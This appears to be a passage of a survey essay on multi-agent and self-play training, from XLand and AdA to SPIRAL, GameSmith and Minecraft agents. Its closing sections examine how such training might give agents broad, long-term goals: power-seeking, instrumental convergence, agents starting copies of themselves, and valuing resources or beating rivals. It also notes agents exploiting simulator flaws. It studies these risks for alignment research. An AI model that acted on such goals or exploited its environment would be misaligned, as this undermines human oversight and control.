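XLand's co-players also didn't learn alongside the agent. The trained co-players were agents from earlier generations whose policies stayed fixed. In OpenAI's hide-and-seek, by contrast, both teams learned at the same time, and every improvement by one changed the task for the other. XLand's agents could create new challenges for one another only when a new generation began.

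Some evidence suggests that the co-players mattered. From the third generation on, the filter selected stronger co-players and more competitive games, and the final agent's advantage over the older agents was largest in competitive games. However, the second generation already earned some reward in 91% of test tasks with only one trained co-player in its pool. The 10th-percentile score rose a great deal after that, but the reward changed at the same point, so it is hard to tell how much of the rise came from a larger pool.

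In a further experiment, the team saved 13 copies of the agent at different points in the fifth generation and had every pair play hide and seek, a game that was not in their training, in 1,000 worlds. Later copies were better at both hiding and seeking. The hiders improved for a while and then the seekers did, which looked like an arms race, even though these copies had never trained against one another. Stooke and colleagues think the agents picked up the skills in other games.

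### A larger task space with limits of its own

XLand supports the third premise within its own task space. The final agent could play many games it had never seen. It had trained on well under a billionth of the possible games, so it can't have relied on memorised solutions.

But the new games all used the same relations, physics and controls as the training games. Training never included hide and seek, for example, but it included games in which one player's goal was to see another player who had a different goal. Generalizing to new games made of familiar parts is the usual benefit of generating tasks by program. *DiscoGen* (2026), which lists XLand's worlds among its examples, describes this benefit as learning to handle a distribution of levels and not only the particular levels seen in training.

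The hand-made tasks differed a little more from the training tasks, and results on them were mixed. Several failures closely match situations the world generator had left out, such as places with no way out and floors with no ramp. A different generator might have prevented these failures, but it would have left out other situations.

The agent received its goal as a small grid of numbers representing relations in XLand, and this format could not express some goals, such as checkmating a king. To give it such a goal, engineers would have had to rebuild part of the network, as engineers did for the Dota 2 agent each time that game changed.

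DeepMind describes the learning process as "limited only by the expressivity of the environment space and agent neural network". The first premise describes the limit set by the environment space. XLand expanded that space from one game to a very large family of related games, but didn't remove the limit.

### Early reactions

Readers disagreed sharply when the results came out. One enthusiastic reader compared XLand to GPT-1, the small language model that OpenAI built two years before GPT-3, and expected two more papers and a few more orders of magnitude of computing power to produce the equivalent of GPT-3 for agents. Another thought that it no longer made sense to call the system narrow, but that it was too limited to call general.

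A sceptic who had worked on smaller, similar projects thought the approach would be too expensive to extend to the real world. Developers would need increasingly realistic simulators, and agents are very good at exploiting flaws in simulated physics. Large teams had spent years building simulators for self-driving cars, and driving is a much more restricted problem. The sceptic also objected that the agents had to learn everything about the world from scratch, and expected such systems to need prior knowledge from pretraining.

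Others admired the result but thought the network had received too much help. During training, it learned to predict whether each relation in its goal was true. It also separately estimated how much reward each option would bring. In one demonstration, the agent was carrying a black pyramid towards an orange floor when it saw a yellow sphere and switched to an easier option that involved the sphere. This switch is less impressive in a network built to compare options.

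The sceptic was more nearly right about pretraining. Capable agents arrived within a few years, but they were developed from language models rather than from larger versions of XLand. Even DeepMind's later game-playing agent, SIMA 2, builds on a pretrained language model.

### AdA

Before that change, DeepMind had extended XLand itself. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) trained AdA, an agent meant to learn a new task while attempting it. They added hidden rules to XLand. For instance, bringing a yellow sphere near a black cube might make both vanish and a purple cube appear. The enlarged task space contained more than 10⁴⁰ tasks, and the team drew a training pool of 25 billion from it.

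AdA tried each task several times, for 10 to 40 seconds each time. The world reset after each attempt, but AdA kept its memory of earlier attempts. Its weights didn't change during a test, so any improvement from one attempt to the next came from this memory. With more attempts, AdA's score rose on over 80% of the held-out tasks.

The team compared AdA with people on 30 new tasks written by hand. Both improved with practice, and AdA improved about as fast as the people or faster, although the people had to deal with delayed controls. AdA solved some tasks that were too fiddly for the people, but the people solved a few that AdA couldn't. One of these required using one object to move another, which almost never happened in AdA's training. In some early trials, the team had a person demonstrate a solution first. This helped AdA with some tasks, but it didn't make up for what the training tasks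 had left out.

The version of AdA in the human comparison trained entirely alone, so its success shows that an agent can learn to handle a wide range of new tasks without co-players, at least inside one simulated world. The experiments on choosing tasks also used agents that trained alone. The team tried a filter like XLand's and a method that favoured tasks with high estimated regret, meaning a large gap between the agent's reward and the best it could have got. Both did far better than choosing tasks at random, which makes it more likely that XLand's filter would also have worked without co-players.

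Agents trained on the pool of 25 billion tasks also did better than agents of the same size trained on 200 million, and the difference was greater for larger networks. Making the networks larger helped less when the tasks were too simple. Bauer and colleagues suggest that multi-agent environments may therefore become important, because they can keep getting more complicated, but they didn't test this.

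A second version of AdA trained on a mixture of single-player tasks and tasks in which two players shared a goal. On cooperative tasks that one player could solve alone, two copies of this agent divided the work and scored much better than one copy with a partner that acted at random. This shows that the agent had learned to cooperate, but not that training with a partner had made it more general, because the two versions of AdA also differed in size, tasks and length of training.

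Few other researchers could have run experiments on this scale. According to *XLand-MiniGrid* (2023), a single training run of AdA took five weeks, which is more than most university laboratories can manage. The paper offers much simpler grid worlds for the same kind of research.

### Later agents trained from scratch

*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MAESTRO, a later method that takes co-players into account when choosing tasks. It keeps a population of co-players and, for each one, a separate collection of environments in which the learner's regret is high. The learner then trains on particular pairs of environment and co-player. Pairing them makes sense because a maze that is easy against a slow opponent may be very hard against a fast one. The agent was tested on human-designed levels and racetracks it hadn't seen, but the games were still laser tag and car racing,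 as in training.

*Kinetix* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024), by contrast, trained an agent without co-players on tens of millions of random puzzles in a simulated two-dimensional world of circles, polygons, joints and thrusters. In every puzzle, the agent had to make a green shape touch a blue one without touching a red one, using whatever motors and thrusters the puzzle supplied. Depending on the shapes, this could amount to walking, grasping an object or landing a spacecraft.

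The training favoured puzzles with high learnability, defined as

p(1 − p)

where p is the agent's success rate. A puzzle that the agent solves half the time scores 0.25, one it solves nine times in ten scores 0.09, and one it always or never solves scores 0. Two other established methods of choosing tasks, including the one on which AdA's regret method was based, did no better here than random choice. Adapting the tasks to the learner therefore doesn't help automatically, and the method has to suit the environment.

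The team tested the agent on human-designed puzzles. It solved most of the small ones at the first attempt and some of the medium ones. When trained further on individual hard puzzles, it learned much faster than an agent starting from scratch and solved some that the other agent never did. All the training and testing took place in the same flat world, and the random generator could in principle have produced every test puzzle.

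Progress on the largest puzzles was slow and uneven. Matthews and colleagues think this is partly because random puzzles with more parts are more likely to be impossible, which leaves fewer that the agent can learn from. Adding parts makes a task space much larger, but may also make useful tasks harder to find.

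## Language models trained by self-play and tested in new games

XLand's agents started from random weights and learned everything from games that shared the same physics and controls. A language model has broad abilities before it plays any game, because during pretraining, its first stage of training, it learns to predict a vast amount of text, including the rules of games, worked mathematics problems and arguments about how to play a poker hand. It can also attempt any task that can be described in words, so engineers don't have to rebuild its network for each new game. If training on games makes such a model better at other things, the transfer is much wider than anything XLand could have shown. But it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from the games and how much comes from abilities the model already had.

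### How a language model plays against itself

On each turn, a program sends the model the rules and the current position as text. The model writes out some reasoning and then a move. The program reads the move, updates the position and sends it to the other player, which is the same model told that it is now playing the other side. The winner gets +1 and the loser −1, or both get 0 for a draw. Training then makes the model more likely to write what the winner wrote, including the reasoning, and less likely to write what the loser wrote. As with Michie's matchboxes, this doesn't separate the good parts of the winner's play from the bad.

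The two players rarely have equal chances of winning. If the first player in noughts and crosses currently wins 60% of games, draws 20% and loses 20%, its average result is 0.4 and the second player's is −0.4. Training on the raw results would then reinforce most of what the model writes when it moves first, however poor, and discourage most of what it writes when it moves second. Subtracting a single average for the whole game wouldn't help, because the two players' results always add up to zero.

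Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, therefore keep a separate running average, called a baseline, for each seat in each game:

A = R − b

b ← αb + (1 − α)R

R is the player's result, b is the baseline for that seat, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how slowly the baseline changes. The value A determines how strongly training encourages or discourages what the player wrote. In the example, a win for the first player counts as +0.6 and a draw as −0.4, because the first player usually does better than a draw. For the second player, a win counts as +1.4 and a draw as +0.4.

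When Liu and colleagues left the baselines out, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none within the first one or two hundred training steps, until it was replying with little more than the word "bet". Its average on reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%. With the baselines, its reasoning stayed at around 1,400 characters and its average rose from 40% to 47%. They attribute the collapse to noise in the raw results, which can push a model towards degenerate answers.

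### What three small games taught

SPIRAL trained language models on only three games: noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker (played with three cards and a single round of betting), and a negotiation game in which players trade resources that each values differently. The team then gave the models eight tests unrelated to games. Six were collections of mathematics problems, many from competitions, and the other two covered advanced science and general knowledge.

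For comparison, the team also trained each model to imitate 25,000 games played by Qwen3-32B, a larger model. The table shows average scores on the eight tests. The number before "B" in a model's name is its size in billions of weights.

| Model | Before | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0% | 39.7% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5% | 46.1% | 49.6% |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8% | 27.0% | 33.8% |
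| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4% | 58.3% | 61.8% |

A gain of ten points in mathematics and science from training on three small games is remarkable, given that AlphaZero's skill at chess was of no use in any other game. But the gains were much smaller for the last two models in the table, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the DeepSeek model. Developers had already trained the Llama model to follow instructions and the DeepSeek model to reason at length, whereas the first three were base models.

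Qwen3-4B-Base reached 43.4% after training on Kuhn poker alone, and adding the other two games raised this by only about one point. The extra games made more difference to how well the model played. Against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, the version trained on all three games won 59.5% of the time on average across those games and three unfamiliar ones, while the best version trained on a single game won 52.9%.

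To test whether it matters that the opponent also learns, Liu and colleagues trained other models against fixed opponents. The model trained against random moves collapsed. The model trained against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite won none of its games early on and 62.5% by the end, but improved less on the reasoning tests than the self-play model did. Liu and colleagues think it had found weaknesses in that one opponent and stopped learning anything else. The self-play model kept winning 51% or 52% of its games against slightly older versions of itself, which they present as a sign that the games stayed challenging as the model improved. The reasoning tests are better evidence, because a model that had stopped improving would also win about half its games against its recent self.

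The team also had another language model, GPT-4.1, sort 290 games and nearly 47,000 mathematics solutions by the kinds of reasoning they contained. One kind was working through cases. For example, a poker player with the lowest card might fold after noting that folding loses one chip and calling loses two. Late in training, this kind of reasoning appeared in 72% of games and 71% of mathematics solutions. Calculating expected values appeared in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions, presumably because fewer mathematics problems call for it. These results fit the idea that reasoning habits carried over from games, but the models may also have learned to work through cases from the many human-written mathematics solutions in their pretraining data.

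### Cooperative games and a judge of reasoning

Two later projects changed what SPIRAL rewarded or which games it used, and both give reasons for caution about small gains on these tests.

*MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) added a cooperative game to the training. The team trained Qwen3-4B on noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker and a small version of Hanabi, a card game in which players share a score and must infer what their partners intend. They report improvements of 28.7% in Leduc Hold'em, a more complicated poker game, and 22.9% in a harder version of Hanabi, neither of which was used in training.

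Outside games, the results were mixed. When the model worked alone, its average on seven tests rose from 60.7% to 62.8%. Most of the gain came from AQUA, a test of algebra word problems, where its score rose from 39.8% to 52.0%. The other six scores rose by less than half a point on average, and the one for a set of advanced science questions fell. A model trained with the SPIRAL method, without any cooperative game, averaged 63.8%. The benefits were clearer in groups of models, which interested Yuan and colleagues more. When copies of the trained model worked together or debated before answering, scores were up to 3.5% higher on average than for groups of the untrained model. Models trained on competitive games did best in debates, and the model trained on Hanabi did best in a cooperative group.

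The other project tried to reward reasoning that would be useful outside games. Winning doesn't distinguish a player who works out the expected value of each option from one who has learned that a bet usually means a strong card. In *STRATAGEM*, Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 read the games and give each player's reasoning two scores, one for how abstract it was and one for whether it developed from turn to turn. They adjusted SPIRAL's training signal accordingly:

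A′ = A·φ + 0.2ψ

The abstraction score, φ, ranges from 0 to 1, so a win based on rules of thumb for card games might count for little. The development score, ψ, ranges from −1 to 1. After this training, Qwen3-4B-Base's score rose from 10% to 20% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and by ten points on a programming test.

The AIME has only thirty questions a year, so that improvement amounts to three more correct answers. When Feng and colleagues ran SPIRAL's own code for comparison, the score on AMC-23, another competition test, fell from 50% to 45%. Liu and colleagues had reported a rise from 42.4% to 61.6% on the same test with the same starting model. The test's small size may also explain this disagreement. Feng and colleagues used two graphics chips where the original team had used eight, but the two results still differ enough that any single score of this kind is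 weak evidence.

### GameSmith's 29 families of games

SPIRAL and MARSHAL each used three games that people had written. *GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used language models to write more games, which makes its experiment the closest so far to a test of whether a growing supply of games makes a language model more general.

Language models can write a game easily enough, but the code may not match the rules, or may reward the wrong player. The team's method limits what can go wrong:

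1. Each new game starts from one of three templates: placing pieces on a grid, betting on hidden cards, or negotiating over resources. The template's fixed code hands out rewards and controls what each player can see.
2. One language model, the designer, writes the rules in plain language. Another, the engineer, writes only the code that is specific to the game, such as which moves are legal and who has won.
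3. A model from a different developer writes its own version from the same rules. If the two versions ever disagree about a result when given the same moves, the team rejects the game.
4. The team also rejects duplicates, then varies the remaining games by changing a rule, the size or the way the position appears in text.

This produced 26 new games. Together with SPIRAL's three, they make 29 families with 336 variants. In one variant of noughts and crosses, the first player cannot start in the centre, and another uses a five-by-five board.

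Training has two stages. The first is distillation, in which a smaller student model learns to imitate a larger teacher model, Qwen3-32B. The teacher plays the games against itself, and the student trains on the teacher's written reasoning and moves. In the second stage, the student plays against a copy of itself and learns from the results.

The second stage needs a new kind of baseline. SPIRAL keeps a running average for each game and seat, but a model that plays hundreds of variants may see each one only a few times, which is too few for a useful average. The new baseline, CRAB, combines two estimates:

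b = (nȳ + κm) / (n + κ)

Here ȳ is the average result of the n other plays of the same game from the same seat in the current round of training. The second estimate, m, is a prediction based on the game's rules and size, learned from all earlier rounds. The team set κ to 4 and played each sampled game five times, so n is usually 4 and the two estimates have equal weight. If the four other plays averaged 0.5 and the prediction is 0.1, the baseline is 0.3. Training also subtracts an estimate of how good the position was before each move, so a player gets less credit for winning from an already strong position.

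Li and colleagues tested four models on thirteen sets of questions about mathematics, general and scientific knowledge, logic, and keeping track of objects and positions. The first three kinds of training in this table all used the same teacher and the same amount of text:

| Training | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base | Mistral-Nemo | GLM-4-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5 | 53.5 | 43.1 | 54.3 |
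| Teacher's solutions to non-game problems | 60.8 | 67.2 | 53.7 | 61.8 |
| Teacher's play in SPIRAL's three games | 60.6 | 68.4 | 42.7 | 62.7 |
| Teacher's play in all 29 families | 62.5 | 70.3 | 47.9 | 65.1 |
| The same, followed by self-play | 64.9 | 73.1 | 48.8 | 65.4 |

Distillation from the teacher accounted for 17 of the 19.4 points that Qwen3-4B-Base gained. The student would have gained 15.3 points from the teacher's solutions to ordinary reasoning problems, without any games. Distillation helped because of the teacher's reasoning, not its moves. When the team trained the student on the moves without the reasoning, its average fell to 28.8, far below where it had started.

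Distillation also isn't multi-agent training, even though the data came from self-play. The teacher's weights didn't change as it played, and the student had no opponent. The student learned to predict text, much as it had in pretraining.

Self-play itself added 2.4 points for Qwen3-4B-Base and between 0.3 and 2.8 for the other models. With SPIRAL's baseline instead of the new one, the 4B model gained only 0.2 points on the same games, and two of the other models got slightly worse. The main comparisons don't include a copy of the distilled student given the same amount of reinforcement learning on single-player problems, so the 2.4-point gain may not depend on having an opponent.

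Self-play could still be important for the largest models, even though its share of the improvement was small here. All four students were small models with a much stronger teacher. The developer of a leading model has no stronger model to distil from, so any further improvement has to come from another source.

Evidence that variety helps comes from a separate comparison, again using distillation, in which Li and colleagues kept the number of recorded games fixed and varied the number of game families. Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 59.1 with four families and 63.5 with 23. Adding records from the same 29 families helped up to about a thousand records, then made no difference. Adding new games therefore helped more than adding examples of familiar ones, as the third premise would predict.

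The gain from four families to 23 was only 4.4 points, however, and the largest step was from four to eight. Training on all 29 families never matched the 23-family average, so a one-point difference may mean nothing. Compared with SPIRAL's three games, the new games raised the 4B model's mathematics score by 6.1 points, but its scores for logic and object tracking fell slightly. Li and colleagues point out that many of the new betting and negotiation games use arithmetic to score a hand or a set of goods, so the teacher's reasoning included many calculations. A larger collection may help partly because it is more likely to include practice in the skills being tested. The new games improved the other three models' scores on every group of tests.

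Mistral-Nemo is the exception to the main result. It did 5.8 points better when trained on the teacher's non-game solutions than on the teacher's game play, and it scored slightly lower after training on SPIRAL's three games than before. The non-game set had some advantages, since 43% of it was competition mathematics and the team had kept only solutions with the right answer, but the other three models still learned more from the games. How much a model gains from games seems to depend a good deal on the abilities it starts with.

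### SIMA 2 and generated worlds

The most capable game-playing agents of the past year get most of their breadth from pretraining. SIMA 2, which DeepMind introduced in November 2025, plays three-dimensional video games by looking at the screen and using a keyboard and mouse. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that it can navigate and solve problems in games it has never encountered. The first SIMA, released about eighteen months earlier, had failed at many kinds of task. DeepMind's researchers credit much of the improvement to Gemini, the Google large language model on which they built SIMA 2.

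Julian Togelius, who studies games and AI at New York University, called the result interesting because earlier attempts to train one system to play many games had not succeeded. NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3* also quotes him calling real-time play from the picture alone "hard mode". XLand's agent also worked from a picture, but it needed its goal as a grid of numbers. An agent built on a language model can take a goal in ordinary words, and may already have learned that a key opens a door or that a pickaxe breaks rock.

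Pretrained models still need environments to practise in. DeepMind's Genie models generate interactive worlds, and Genie 4, the 2026 version, could offer a way round the limit that a fixed simulator puts on agents such as XLand's, because a designer would no longer have to decide in advance which objects and layouts a world could contain. A person or another model still has to choose a goal and judge whether the agent has reached it. Agents could also exploit errors in a generated world, as they did with the flaw in the hide-and-seek simulation. Generating more worlds does not make the training multi-agent if only one agent explores them.

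### Four agents finish Minecraft

In October 2026, DeepMind described a team of language-model agents that finished Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials, build tools and can reach an optional ending by killing a creature called the Ender Dragon. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) reports that four copies of the same general-purpose coding agent started in a newly generated world with one objective, to defeat the dragon. Their instructions included no game strategy and assigned no roles.

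The agents acted by writing short programs, such as one to walk to a certain place and mine all the iron nearby. A free library called Mineflayer carried out the programs' commands and returned a description of what happened. The agents could also message one another and write to a shared memory. They won after 27 hours and 14 minutes, having run 2,783 programs and died 605 times.

The agents divided the work within the first 15 minutes. One collected food, one mined diamonds, one made tools, and one prepared a portal to the next part of the game. When an agent drowned while carrying all twelve items needed to reach the dragon, two agents sent a teammate the items' exact location, and the teammate collected them two and a half minutes before they would have vanished. To find an underground stronghold, one agent threw two objects that fly towards it, recorded their paths, and calculated where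 the paths crossed, which was 43 metres from the right room.

The fight with the dragon took almost fourteen hours, and the dragon killed the agents 69 times. Around the twenty-first hour of the run, one agent worked out that crystals on top of ten pillars were restoring the dragon's health. Any guide to the game explains this, and Gemini had very probably learned from several, but that did not ensure that it used the fact at the right time.

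Faldor and colleagues list several limitations. The game was on its Easy setting. Mineflayer gave the agents exact information about their surroundings, including blocks hidden behind rock, and planned their routes, which made the task much easier than playing from the screen as SIMA 2 does. More than a fifth of the programs ended in an error. The agents were run only once, so their success rate is unknown. Gemini had also learned so much about Minecraft from its training data that the run didn't test whether it could play a game it had never seen.

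The agents stayed active for about a day after winning but ran only 56 more programs in that time, compared with roughly a hundred an hour before the win. Faldor and colleagues don't describe what those programs did.

The agents cooperated during a test, but they weren't trained together, and Gemini's weights didn't change during the run. The agents stored what they learned about the dragon in notes and saved code, and a new agent without these would have had to learn it again. Their teamwork shows that a pretrained model can divide up work and correct a teammate's false report, but not how it gained these abilities. It may have learned them from the large amount people have written about working in teams. The task also didn't strictly require a team. A month earlier, in a project that Faldor and colleagues cite, a single agent based on Claude Opus 5 had killed the dragon on a harder setting,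 although it had 37 tools made specially for Minecraft.

### Sharpening old abilities or adding new ones

SPIRAL and GameSmith leave open two explanations of why self-play helps. It might make a model more reliable at things it already did occasionally after pretraining, or it might give the model new abilities. If it mostly improves reliability, then pretraining is the main source of generality, and training among other agents is a way to bring it out. In the debate over easy and hard paths, the path to generality would then have been learning to predict text.

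Several results support the sharpening explanation. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base did worse against Gemini 2.0 Flash than random moves did, both at noughts and crosses and at Kuhn poker. Since the model can discuss the rules of noughts and crosses, it was probably making illegal moves or replying in the wrong format, and learning to avoid these errors may account for some of its early progress. Liu and colleagues also tested an instruction-tuned model without SPIRAL's training, and it won 57.6% of its games on average, almost as many as the model trained on all three games.

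MARSHAL's largest gain in mathematics looks similar. The untrained model scored 39.8% on the algebra test when it worked alone, but 80.7% when copies of it debated each question before answering. Debate can correct mistakes, but it is unlikely to have supplied that much algebra, so the model must already have had most of the ability and failed to use it when working alone.

The main evidence for new abilities is the comparison with fixed opponents. Training against random opponents made the model worse, and training against a fixed language model helped less than self-play did. If training only taught the model to use what it already knew, almost any opponent might have worked. The DeepSeek model provides further evidence. It had already had long training in reasoning, but it still gained 1.4 points from self-play, while imitating a larger model's games made it worse. Both results are also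 compatible with sharpening existing abilities, because self-play could simply be a better way to do that, and the DeepSeek model's gain is small.

A more direct test would give the untrained model many attempts at each problem. If it solves a problem with probability p each time, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that succeeds once in fifty attempts on average scores poorly on an ordinary test, but it has an 87% chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts. If the untrained model can eventually solve everything that the trained one can, training has probably made existing abilities more reliable. The trained model has probably learned something new if it solves problems that the untrained one never does in thousands of attempts. Li and colleagues averaged four attempts per question, which is too few to distinguish these cases.

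A model can pass this test by guessing, because every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999 and 256 random guesses would include the right one more than a fifth of the time. Researchers would also have to check the reasoning, or use problems that require a proof or a working program. They would need to compare the model with a copy trained alone on equally varied tasks to show that a new ability came from training against opponents.

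Even a perfect version of the test would leave some room for argument, because becoming more reliable at small steps can amount to gaining a new ability in a long task. Suppose a task has twenty steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the task about once in a million attempts, and researchers who gave it ten thousand attempts would conclude that it couldn't do the task. If training raised its success rate at each step to 95%, it would complete the task more than a third of the time, even though it could already do each step some of the time before training.

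## Why multi-agent training might broaden an agent's goals

XLand, SPIRAL and GameSmith all measured what trained agents could do, whereas the fourth premise is that training among other learners broadens agents' goals.

### The parts of goal scope

A goal's scope has three parts: how far ahead the agent looks, whether it can ever fully meet the goal, and which outcomes the goal covers.

In reinforcement learning, the discount γ sets how far ahead the training reward reaches. If an agent receives a reward of 1 at every step for ever, the discounted total is

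1 + γ + γ² + … = 1 / (1 − γ)

With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the effective horizon is about 100 steps. Rewards lose value gradually with delay, so a reward 100 steps away still counts for 37% of its full value, and one 500 steps away for less than 1%. Berner and colleagues convert the horizon into playing time by multiplying it by the length of a step, which is 0.133 seconds in their Dota 2 games. A discount factor of 0.99 would therefore reach about 13 seconds ahead, while 0.9993 reaches about three minutes.

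The second part is whether the goal has a stopping point. An agent that aims to hold five units of food can stop collecting at five, but one that aims to hold as many as possible always has a reason to collect more. In a simulated world with only five units, both agents collect all five, so their behavior looks the same. They behave differently only in a world with more food, such as one with fifty units.

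The third part is the range of outcomes the agent cares about. It may care about the units in one room, or about every unit anywhere, including kinds it has never seen. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, call a goal broadly scoped if it applies to long timeframes, large scales, wide ranges of tasks or unprecedented situations.

A goal can be broad in one respect and narrow in another:

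| Goal | How far ahead | Can the agent fully meet it? | Outcomes covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win this game of chess | To the end of the game | Yes | One board |
| Hold five units when the episode ends | To the end of the episode | Yes | One simulated world |
| Hold as many units as possible when the episode ends | To the end of the episode | No | One simulated world |
| Keep these five units safe for ever | No limit | At any given moment, but never for good | Five units and whatever threatens them |
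| Hold as many units as possible, anywhere, for ever | No limit | No | Everything the agent could turn into units |

An agent's persistence and ability are both separate from the scope of its goals. A thermostat may run for thirty years, but it responds only to the current temperature of one room.

An agent may keep acting even when its goal has a stopping point. Ngo and colleagues describe an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, about an agent that tries to make success as likely as possible. If its goal is to hold five units and it is 99% sure that it does, it could count them again, then build a fence, then drive away anyone who might steal them. Each precaution would raise the probability a little. But the agent will only keep going if it cares about tiny gains. If it would give up one percentage point of probability to avoid building a fence, it will stop at 99%,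 because a fence can add at most one point. Richard Ngo compares this to wanting a coffee. Most people order one, even though ordering ten would make it more certain that at least one arrived.

### An agent's own goal

An agent's design objective is what its designers, or evolution, selected it to do well. Its own goal, if it has one, is what it tries to bring about. Insects help run complicated societies without knowing it, an example of what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls "competence without comprehension". Ngo thinks AlphaStar and OpenAI Five probably also have competence without comprehension. Similarly, an agent that trades shares very well might accumulate a great deal of power without aiming for it.

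Ngo and colleagues define an agent as having goals of its own if it consistently chooses its behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to outcomes it favours. Such goals are fairly easy to locate in PlaNet, a system from 2018. PlaNet learned one model that estimates the current state, a second that predicts how actions will change that state, and a third that predicts reward. Before acting, it generates many sequences of actions, predicts the results of each, and adds up the predicted rewards. If the reward model has learned to recognise desirable outcomes, those outcomes are PlaNet's goals.

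OpenAI Five has no separate planner, so any goal it had would be hidden in its network's weights. Such networks can learn parts of the planning process without being designed to. Ngo and colleagues cite a simple car-racing agent that learned to predict the results of its actions as a by-product of learning to drive.

Ngo breaks goal-directed agency down into six traits, each of which an agent can have to a greater or lesser degree:

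1. Self-awareness: it understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world.
2. Planning: it considers many possible sequences of actions, including long ones.
3. Consequentialism: it chooses between plans by the value of their outcomes.
4. Scale: its choices take account of effects that are far away or far in the future.
5. Coherence: it is unified in carrying out the plan it judges best.
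6. Flexibility: it adapts its plans when circumstances change.

AlphaZero chooses chess moves by planning far ahead, but its search covers only board positions. It cannot take into account the computer it runs on or anything that happens after the game.

The scale of an agent's goals matters most for the fourth premise because it determines how useful power is to the agent. Nick Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same instrumental goals, or means to an end, such as survival and resources, because these help with almost any final goal. As Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". But Ngo and colleagues point out that a coffee-fetching robot needs to survive only until it has fetched the coffee. An agent has a reason to gather resources on a large scale only if its final goal is large enough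 to need them.

### Whether competition rewards longer plans

The argument for the fourth premise starts with the claim that agents in a complicated world will generally do better if they consider the effects of their actions over long periods. Ngo expects competition to add to the pressure to think long-term, because an agent gains by planning further ahead than its rivals and by adjusting its plans when they interfere.

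OpenAI Five offers some support. Berner and colleagues took an agent trained with a three-minute horizon and continued its training with longer ones. Its win rate against the original agent rose with the horizon, up to the longest they tried, between six and twelve minutes, although the gains became smaller, so looking further ahead helps to win matches. But all these horizons fit inside a single match, since a game of 20,000 steps lasts about 44 minutes, and the engineers lengthened the horizon themselves.

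Acting well over a longer period also doesn't require a goal. Training could have reinforced whatever OpenAI Five did that tended to help ten minutes later, without the agent representing that later benefit. Ngo doubts that agency comes automatically with intelligence, and thinks training has to select for it. The human visual system, for example, does very useful processing but isn't very goal-directed. He also gives the opposing argument that humans developed general intelligence because they needed to achieve their goals in an open-ended world. If so, it may be hard to train general intelligence without also training agency.

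Interaction can also favour altruism. Suppose that helping lowers an agent's payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 3. If helpers are paired with helpers 70% of the time, they average 0.7 × 3 − 1 = 1.1. If selfish agents are paired with helpers 30% of the time, they average 0.3 × 3 = 0.9, so selection favours the helpers. With random pairing, both kinds would meet helpers equally often, and selfish agents would average 1 more than helpers.

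Humans who helped others could meet other helpers more often than by chance, because people could recognise relatives, watch how others behaved, tell each other what they had seen and choose their partners. The effect of multi-agent training on agents' goals may therefore depend on details such as whether agents can remember one another, as well as on whether they compete.

### From small worlds to large goals

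No simulation rewards an agent for what happens in a hundred years. If agents acquire goals on that scale, they must do so by generalising a goal they learned in a small world to a much larger one.

Ngo's main example is people, some of whom hope to affect the world for thousands of years even though evolution never selected them for caring about distant centuries. Ngo and colleagues add that humans evolved to seek the approval of those around them, but now often seek it from huge numbers of strangers. An agent that ran for only an hour might still pursue a long-term goal by starting new copies of itself with the same goal, much as people pass long projects on to their successors.

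OpenAI trained the language model InstructGPT to follow instructions in English, but it also followed them in French, so it seems to have learned something more general than its training required. Ngo and colleagues suggest that a later system might follow instructions on tasks much longer than any it had trained on. Networks also tend to learn simple solutions, and a goal without limits may be simpler to represent than one with them. "Gather units", for example, omits the time limit in "gather units until step 900". If both goals earn the same reward in training, the agent may learn the broader one.

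But a goal that is simpler to state in English may not be simpler to represent in a network. An agent that has only known 900-step episodes might have no concept of step 901, and so need no rule to exclude it. Ngo similarly says that if he wanted to put a cup on a table and this somehow required world peace, he would give up, because he had never meant the goal to apply in such a strange situation. Goals can also depend on context more systematically. *What goals will AIs have?*, a list of hypotheses about future systems, includes agents that pursue one goal under some conditions and another otherwise. Such an agent might hoard in a simulation and follow instructions at work.

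The human example is also ambiguous. As Ngo notes, people took over the planet without anyone planning centuries ahead, because many individuals each made a slightly better tool or explored slightly further. Evolution may also have given people a direct drive for power, so it is hard to tell how much of their ambition comes from reasoning that power is useful.

Developers may deliberately try to produce this kind of generalisation. An AI running a company would have to weigh consequences years ahead, and no practical simulation could fully cover that span. Customer demand might therefore lead developers to build AIs with longer-term goals, whether or not those AIs had trained with other agents.

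### Resources and rivals

Generalisation could broaden any goal, including a harmless one. The multi-agent argument also gives a reason to expect specific goals, such as gathering resources or beating rivals.

Bostrom's thesis concerns an agent that already has a goal and works out that resources would help achieve it, whereas Ngo describes how an agent acquires goals. In a world where agents compete for food, gathering resources and building coalitions might help in nearly every situation. Training would repeatedly reinforce these behaviors until the agent valued them for their own sake. It might then keep gathering resources in a larger setting, even when it had no further use for them.

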